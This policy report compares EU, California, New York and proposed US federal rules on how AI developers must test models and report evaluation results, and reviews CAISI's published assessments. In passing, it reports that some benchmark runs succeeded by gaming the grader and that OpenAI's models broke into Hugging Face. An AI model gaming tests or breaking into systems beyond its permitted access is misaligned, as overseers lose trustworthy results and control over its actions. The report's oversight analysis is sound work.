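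Adoption is easier to measure than benefit, but still hard. Lane mentions downloads, purchases, citations and surveys, but these can all include people who own a standard and do not follow it. The report also recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, since researchers may be unable to reconstruct the baseline later. There is still time to do this for the TEVV standard.

NIST could run a smaller experiment now. It could give the same evaluation results to two randomly chosen groups of procurement officials, one with an ordinary report and one with a completed template, and see which group more often notices that two scores are not comparable. This would take months rather than years and would test the step on which the case for templates depends, though it would not show that templates prevent harm. Lane's report is explicitly a starting point for discussion and does not apply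 the method to any actual AI standard. Legislators in Texas and Colorado rewarded use of NIST's framework without that kind of evidence.

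## What European Union law requires evaluation reports to contain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to evaluate them and document the results. The Act sets out this duty in a few sentences, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the duty since August 2026.

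The earlier example of developers A and B can show how exact the rules are. A's 62% counted any success within ten attempts, while B's 55% counted only first attempts. A useful rule would therefore require reports to state both the number of attempts and the first-attempt score.

### The duty in the Act

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, usually its developer. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm arising specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model is presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

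*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The law refers to standardised protocols, but none exist for most systemic risks. The EU has not yet adopted a harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. In practice, a developer's duty therefore depends on what counts as the state of the art, which changes from year to year.

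Annex XI of the Act lists what developers must document. Its first section applies to nearly all general-purpose models and covers facts such as the number of parameters. The second section applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its adversarial testing and any changes it made to the model, such as further training. The AI Office can request all of this, but the Act does not require the developer to publish it.

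Developer A could write that its criterion was a solved task, its metric was the share of tasks solved, and its result was 62%. The AI Office could reasonably reply that a "detailed" description must mention the ten attempts. But the annex does not mention the number of attempts, so the two sides would be arguing about what "detailed" means.

### What signing the Code changes

The duties in Article 55 are binding. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how to meet them, but signing the Code is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance that brings signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the full text hosted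 by one of its drafters (Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*).

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaching the Code. A signatory that leaves an item out of its report has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it has weakened its main evidence of compliance. The Commission's guidelines suggest that developers that do not sign the Code compare their own measures with those in it, so the Code's list of contents is likely to influence their reports too.

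The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluations. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not on the list. Many signatories are too small for the safety chapter to matter to them. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, though they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

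### Rigor under Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND had organized its suggestions around the same three qualities two months before the final Code came out.

The Code's glossary gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate each quality:

- For internal validity, the results must be as accurate as is scientifically possible in the test setting. Evidence might include a large enough sample, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, and close inspection of transcripts.
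- For external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- For reproducibility, a developer might have an independent team repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office its code, data and elicitation methods.

These examples cover much of the guidance from NIST and the institutes. But the glossary introduces them with "may be shown by, e.g.", so a developer can choose among them or use other evidence. One company could offer confidence intervals and another blind grading, and both could claim internal validity.

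The appendix sets firmer requirements for elicitation. A developer must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, and it must test the model with tools and scaffolding similar to those its customers will use. These requirements give the AI Office a basis for objecting to a weak test. For example, in the UK institute's cyber tests, the higher token limit that revealed extra abilities cost only about $10 a run, so a developer that set a low limit would struggle to argue that criminals could not afford a higher one.

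The appendix also requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, along with enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. A developer that could not find any must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

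Appendix 3 applies to the complete risk assessment that a developer must finish before it puts a model on the market, and to later assessments after major changes. The Code exempts from Appendix 3 the lighter evaluations that developers also run at intervals during training and after release.

### What goes into the Model Report

Signatories record the outcome in a Safety and Security Model Report, which must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. This makes it harder for a developer to run eight benchmarks and report only the best three, although the developer still judges which results are relevant.

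The report must also describe how the developer ran the evaluations, which tests and tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance. In a separate part, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. The requirement to state these conditions is a substantial addition, because none of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues scored gave the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

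The requirements differ in how much they let the developer decide. In the table below, a principle is a quality the evaluation must have, a named item is a subject the report must cover in whatever form the developer chooses, and a fixed field is a single defined fact that every report must record in the same way.

| Requirement | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | Act, Article 55 | Principle |
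| Describe evaluation strategies and results, with criteria, metrics and the method for finding limitations | Act, Annex XI | Named item |
| Describe adversarial testing | Act, Annex XI | Named item |
| Ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Code, Appendix 3.1 | Principle |
| Match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers | Code, Appendix 3.2 | Principle |
| Give evaluators adequate time, access and resources | Code, Appendix 3.4 | Principle, with 20 business days as an example |
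| Report all relevant results, and how the developer tested, scored and elicited the model | Code, Measure 7.3 | Named item |
| Compare scores with human baselines, where applicable | Code, Measure 7.3 | Named item |
| Supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Code, Measure 7.3 | Close to a fixed field |
| Describe the access and resources that evaluators had | Code, Measure 7.3 | Named item |
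| Justify accepting the risks, and state what would undermine the justification | Code, Measure 7.2 | Named item |
| Explain the choice of outside evaluator, or the lack of one | Code, Measure 7.4 | Named item |

The table has no row for the number of attempts, the token limit or the confidence interval because neither text requires them by name. Developer A would probably have to mention its ten attempts when describing how it scored the test, but it could do so in a sentence on page 90, while Developer B could put its own number in an appendix or leave readers to infer it. Neither developer would have to provide the figure that would make the two scores comparable.

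The rule on samples is the most exact in the table, since anyone can count to five. It is also useful, because a reader can see what the questions looked like and how the model answered them. But five samples are too few to reveal most faults. On one of CAISI's own benchmarks, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by gaming the grader. If a developer's test had the same rate, the chance that five random samples would include at least one such run is

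1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

The AI Office would need 61 samples for a 95% chance. The Code lets it get that many by asking for a "sufficiently large number", but it has to know to ask. A developer must also supply any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, even if they were not among the random samples.

The Code is much more exact about reporting serious incidents than about reporting evaluations. It lists nine items for an incident report, including the start and end dates, the harm, the people affected and the model involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

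Even an exact list of what reports must contain does not guarantee that regulators hear of an incident first. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

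### Who sees the report

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version must give the signatory's reasons for accepting the risks but need not include its evaluation results, so the AI Office could have to wait about three weeks after a release to see the evidence behind those reasons.

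A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is less than a month from release. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports.

Signatories must publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they only have to describe the results at a high level. Developer A could meet this standard by publishing that its model had "moderate" coding abilities. Many companies publish far more in the reports they release with new models, but the Code does not require them to.

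This secrecy limits who can find mistakes. Outside researchers found the format problem in OpenAI's virology score because OpenAI had published the score. If a similar problem appeared only in a confidential report, the AI Office's staff would have to notice it themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. Today's leading models came out after that date, so the extra year mostly benefits older ones.

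The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict the model's access to the EU market or impose the fines described earlier (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that answers a request for information vaguely therefore takes a bigger risk than one that ignores a NIST guideline.

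The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and says that in the new requests, the AI Office assumes companies have already prepared their documentation. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. Nobody outside the process can yet tell how much detail will satisfy the AI Office.

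The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Reports with no common format take longer to read, which makes a staff shortage worse.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, did not change the evaluation duty for general-purpose models or the date its enforcement begins. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). For example, a system that decides who qualifies for public benefits does not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement until December 2027. The amendment also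 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Two templates, and none for evaluations

One of the EU's two forms for general-purpose models, the Model Documentation Form, is part of the Code's transparency chapter and covers the first section of Annex XI. Signatories must record everything on the form, but they may use a different layout. The form marks each item with who may receive it: the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Some fields require precise answers, such as the number of parameters to at least two significant figures. Evaluation results belong to the second section of the annex. The Code has no form for that section and instead sets a general duty to keep a "detailed description".

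The other form is a template for summarizing training data, which the Commission published in July 2025. Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including those that did not sign the Code, to publish a summary that follows this template. The summary must include the main datasets used and the websites from which the developer collected the most data, normally the top 10% by volume. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles can look in the same place in every summary. This rule is binding, specific and public, and no EU rule on evaluation results is all three.

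The simplest explanation for the difference is that lawmakers required a template for training data but not for evaluations. The two documents also have different readers. Copyright holders cannot question a developer, so the public summary has to contain the information they would otherwise ask for. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, and with perhaps 15 developers to supervise, a form may have seemed unnecessary.

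Another likely reason is that nobody has settled how to test for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and the Code's drafters wanted companies to be free to develop better methods. They also had to keep requirements proportionate to each model's risks. These are reasons to leave the choice of tests open, but as with other templates, the Code could still require companies to record basic settings. It already combines a flexible method with a few exact requirements, such as its rules on random samples and incident reports.

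Before the Code existed, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed a dedicated EU taskforce on evaluation standards that could adapt them as the field changed. The EU now has a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. At its July 2026 meeting, members discussed monitoring models after release and what a developer may do if a competitor releases an unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The account does not mention a template for evaluation results.

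There is no public sign that the Commission is preparing one, though it has begun to publish more detailed guidance on the Code. In October 2026 it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a checklist for a different part of the safety chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report focuses on that measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The duty to describe "how the evaluations were conducted" would benefit from similar guidance.

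The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, which would make July 2027 a natural time to add a template. The AI Office could act sooner by sending every developer the same table of questions in its next round of information requests. The Office could then compare A's 62% with B's 55%, but the developers' customers and outside researchers could do so only if the answers were published.

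## What United States law requires, and what Congress has proposed

No federal statute requires AI developers to evaluate their models or report the results. The binding American rules come from states, chiefly California and New York, and differ from Europe's. A company that signs the EU code gives the AI Office a full report but may publish only a summary or nothing. California requires a large developer to publish a summary when it releases a model, but does not require it to submit the full report.

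### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, and three of them bear directly on evaluation:

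- "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices";
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the developer's precautions.

The word "approaches" makes the requirement weak. The act does not name a standard or require a developer to adopt one, so a developer could write that it reviews NIST's guidance and uses what it finds helpful.

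The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report can be part of a longer system card, the document many companies already publish with each model. It must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

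The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states require the harm to come from a "single incident". The act therefore does not require a report on how well a model writes code or answers questions about unemployment benefits.

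Suppose Developer A from the earlier example tests its model on 200 hacking tasks, and its framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of them. The model solves 43% on the first attempt and 62% within ten attempts, so it is below the threshold on one measure and above it on the other. SB 53 requires A to describe how it assesses the threshold, but not to fix the number of attempts. If A's framework doesn't specify the number, A can pick the measure after seeing both scores.

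The act also lets the developer choose the tests, the token limit, the statistics and the layout of the report. It is more specific about simpler matters. Every transparency report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. When a serious incident occurs, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services the date, why the event qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in the detail of their transparency reports.

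The law's strongest provision for evaluation requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If A promised in its framework to report first-attempt scores, or to follow NIST AI 800-2, it would break the law by failing to do so. NIST's guidance could gain legal force this way without any legislature naming it, but only if a developer chose to commit to it. A cautious lawyer would advise against such a specific commitment, since a vague promise is harder to break. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

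SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could apply to some selective reporting. If A published only the 43%, without mentioning that its model passed the threshold when given ten attempts, the attorney general could argue that the report misled readers about what a persistent attacker could do.

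Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would be about $600 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments that finalized it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

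Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's, but they made it less specific about evaluation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The final act omits this requirement, which was close to what the Network later recommended.

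New York requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. As in California, the framework must cover the use of national and international standards, and the developer chooses the tests, settings, statistics and format.

New York may become stricter through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine says the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The department could try to use them to require a standard table of test settings. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power over the contents of transparency reports. A developer that sells the same model in both states would probably fill in the table once and publish it everywhere.

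The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general can sue to collect it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027, so there have been no cases yet.

### A framework and a model report in California's first weeks

An early dispute about OpenAI shows how much can depend on evaluation choices that SB 53 leaves open. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "high" and "critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it tries to measure everything the attacker in its threat model could extract, so it tests at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This resembles the UK institute's recommendations on elicitation, but the framework does not specify a number of attempts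 or a statistical method.

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with a system card. It was the first model the company treated as "high" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required OpenAI to protect such a model against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

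OpenAI had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. After the accusation, the company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that proxy evaluations and its own experts' judgment had shown no such autonomy.

SB 53 does not specify how closely a proxy must match the ability it stands in for. To win a case like this one, the attorney general would have to persuade a court either that the Midas Project read the framework correctly or that, under OpenAI's reading, the company's evidence on autonomy was too weak. The complaint came from a private group and was not an enforcement action.

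Guidance from the institutes could hardly have influenced either document, because the Network published its guide in July 2026 and NIST's draft was only six days old when the system card came out. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so the next editions will be a better test of whether developers cite either guide and promise to follow it.

### Three bills in Congress

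Members of Congress have made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who would do the testing and how much the government would prescribe.

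**The FRONTIER Act.** This bill grew out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have made CAISI permanent and had it license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July and kept the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and has a new under secretary of commerce write the rules for frameworks and verifiers.

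Under the July text, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. If the framework did not specify a number of attempts, A could pass both checks and still report 62% without explanation. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still relies on verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

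Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Comparable results are more urgent here than under FRONTIER because a model's release would depend on approval. If one verifier counts the best of ten attempts and another counts only the first, the regulator could approve the more dangerous of two models.

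Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. NIST's center, now CAISSI, could also hold developers to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models.

To enforce such a limit, CAISSI would first have to standardize the tasks, token limit and elicitation method it uses to measure growth. In the UK institute's cyber tests, the estimated growth trend was about 60% steeper with a high token limit than with a low one, so a developer could be within the legal limit on one version of the test and over it on the other.

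| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets evaluation rules** | New Commerce regulator, with no binding safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Federal government, with binding safety standards |
| **Who tests or verifies** | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Release of a model** | Government can block it | Needs approval | Must meet standards, and government can block it |
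| **Role of NIST's center** | None in the July text | None that Hashim and colleagues describe | Can set limits on growth in capabilities and require human oversight |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Neither the SAFE sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a fixed format for evaluation reports. The regulator might write one later under any of the bills. This would be easiest under SAFE, since government staff would run the tests and could record every result the same way. Under the other two, the regulator could require verifiers to use a common template as a condition of their license.

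The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for advanced AI, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). New York could therefore still require a detailed table of test settings if Congress required only a summary. A developer might then have to describe the same test in three formats, though a federal template could reduce this duplication if states accepted it.

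### Who should judge the tests

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that Congress should not write technical methods into law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for relying on competing specialists who can adapt as AI abilities and best practices change. Competition may make verifiers faster and more skilled. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, it also rewards the verifiers that scrutinize them least.

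The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises this problem about existing practice, in which safety claims rest on tests by the developer or a company it selected. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. FRONTIER's July text had a milder remedy, which was to have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An annual report might reveal that verifiers had lost their independence, but it would not change who pays them.

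Others want the government to set the rules itself. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, called for binding government standards and said that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". That month, Schiff favored independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Monitors with access to the logs could compare how many benchmarks a developer ran with how many it reported, which readers of the finished report cannot do. Employees could also reveal this, but Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July version of FRONTIER for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

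The Washington Examiner reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and about data-sharing requirements in the June draft. These complaints are stronger against repeated outside audits, which take up staff time and expose trade secrets, than against a requirement to report settings that the testing software has already recorded.

A harder problem for all three bills is that some of the methods they need do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law. It argues that the blueprint's duties have to follow a sequence, because evaluations of severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits all depend on methods that somebody must develop first. A law that skipped this step could require a verifier to certify a model against loss of control before there was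 an agreed way to test for it.

That is a good reason to phase in the duties. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A better schedule would have developers report the model version, the number of attempts and the token limit almost at once, while the center used the 18 months to work on tests for the risks that are hardest to measure.

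Audits may start before Congress passes any of these bills or decides what an audit must cover. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a federal task force on AI, has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

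## What the institutes may test, publish and compel

None of the three proposals in Congress is law, so NIST's center can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. UK AISI also needs developers' consent. Of the government evaluators covered so far, only the EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents or insist on evaluating its model.

### Access by agreement

NIST's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other leading developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it would also evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

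In Britain, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". The institute has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* presented the company's American and British agreements, both of which involve testing its most advanced models and assessing their safeguards.

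Developers benefit in return, because an evaluator who knows how real attackers work may find weaknesses that a company's own staff would miss. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that government institutes have national security information that AI companies lack.

A developer can refuse to show an institute its model, and neither institute can block a release if a test goes badly. A developer could also stop cooperating after an embarrassing report, so an institute has a reason to be cautious about what it publishes. The US government has stronger powers outside NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

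The developer's consent matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on its own servers. For comparison, it also tested American models with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so CAISI needed the developers' help.

Limited access can also weaken a result. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had not yet released the model's weights. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and reported a wider confidence interval than for other models.

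### Checking CAISI against its own advice

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, three months after its draft guide to benchmark tests. It concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

The evaluation follows the guide's advice on settings well. CAISI names the hardware and the agent software, says it used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gives the token budget for each agent test. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, to rule out a faulty set-up. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The choice of benchmarks matters because those DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months.

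CAISI did less well at reporting uncertainty. It gave a 95% interval for each model's overall score but none for the nine individual benchmarks, and it did not state the number of attempts per question. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published in July, repeats DeepSeek's score with a standard error of 5.4 points, which implies a 95% interval from about 33% to 54%.

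The overall scores have a similar problem. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, and CAISI calls the two "similar". If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 105 points. At the upper end, DeepSeek's odds of solving a task would be roughly 1.8 times as high as GPT-5.4 mini's. The scores are therefore consistent with the models being equally capable, but they don't establish that they are.

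CAISI warned that its scores on a software repair benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budget. It also disclosed that DeepSeek's only listed cyber score, 32%, was an estimate from a subset of the 285 challenges, but it did not give the subset's size or a margin of error.

The headline claim is broader than these results support. The eight-month lag comes from a score that gives equal weight to five subjects, and DeepSeek's position varied greatly among them. It scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics tests, close to the best American model, but 46% on an abstract reasoning test where that model scored 79%. A company that wanted help with mathematics would learn little from the average. The draft guide recommends qualified claims, which here would have meant limiting the lag to this mix of tests and giving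 an interval for the number of months.

The July assessment was better. It gave a margin of error for nearly every benchmark score and described the set-up in an appendix. But for the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower, and it did not report whether the other models received the same prompt or similar help. Within weeks, the center also published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave 24% and did not explain the difference.

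### A classified test of cyber ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber abilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold in this process becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order does not specify the threshold.

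The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides where to set the threshold. NIST's role is small. The agencies must consult it when they design the process, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order says this section does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

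The Congressional Research Service sees three possible gaps in this arrangement. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The American framework allows a maximum of 30 days, whereas the EU's code of practice treats a similar period, 20 business days, as appropriate for most evaluations.

### The halt to public reports

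About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models.

If there was such an instruction, it did not cover everything. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center published a third on September 17, on the cyber abilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 assessment even included scores for American models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

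All three reports were about Chinese models, as were CAISI's evaluations before June, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025. NIST's news list shows no report devoted to an American model since the center took the name CAISI in June 2025. An order to withhold reports on American models would therefore have changed little that the public could see, and outsiders cannot tell which reports, if any, it stopped.

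### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, its measures or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). That month, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing some of its reports.

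The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

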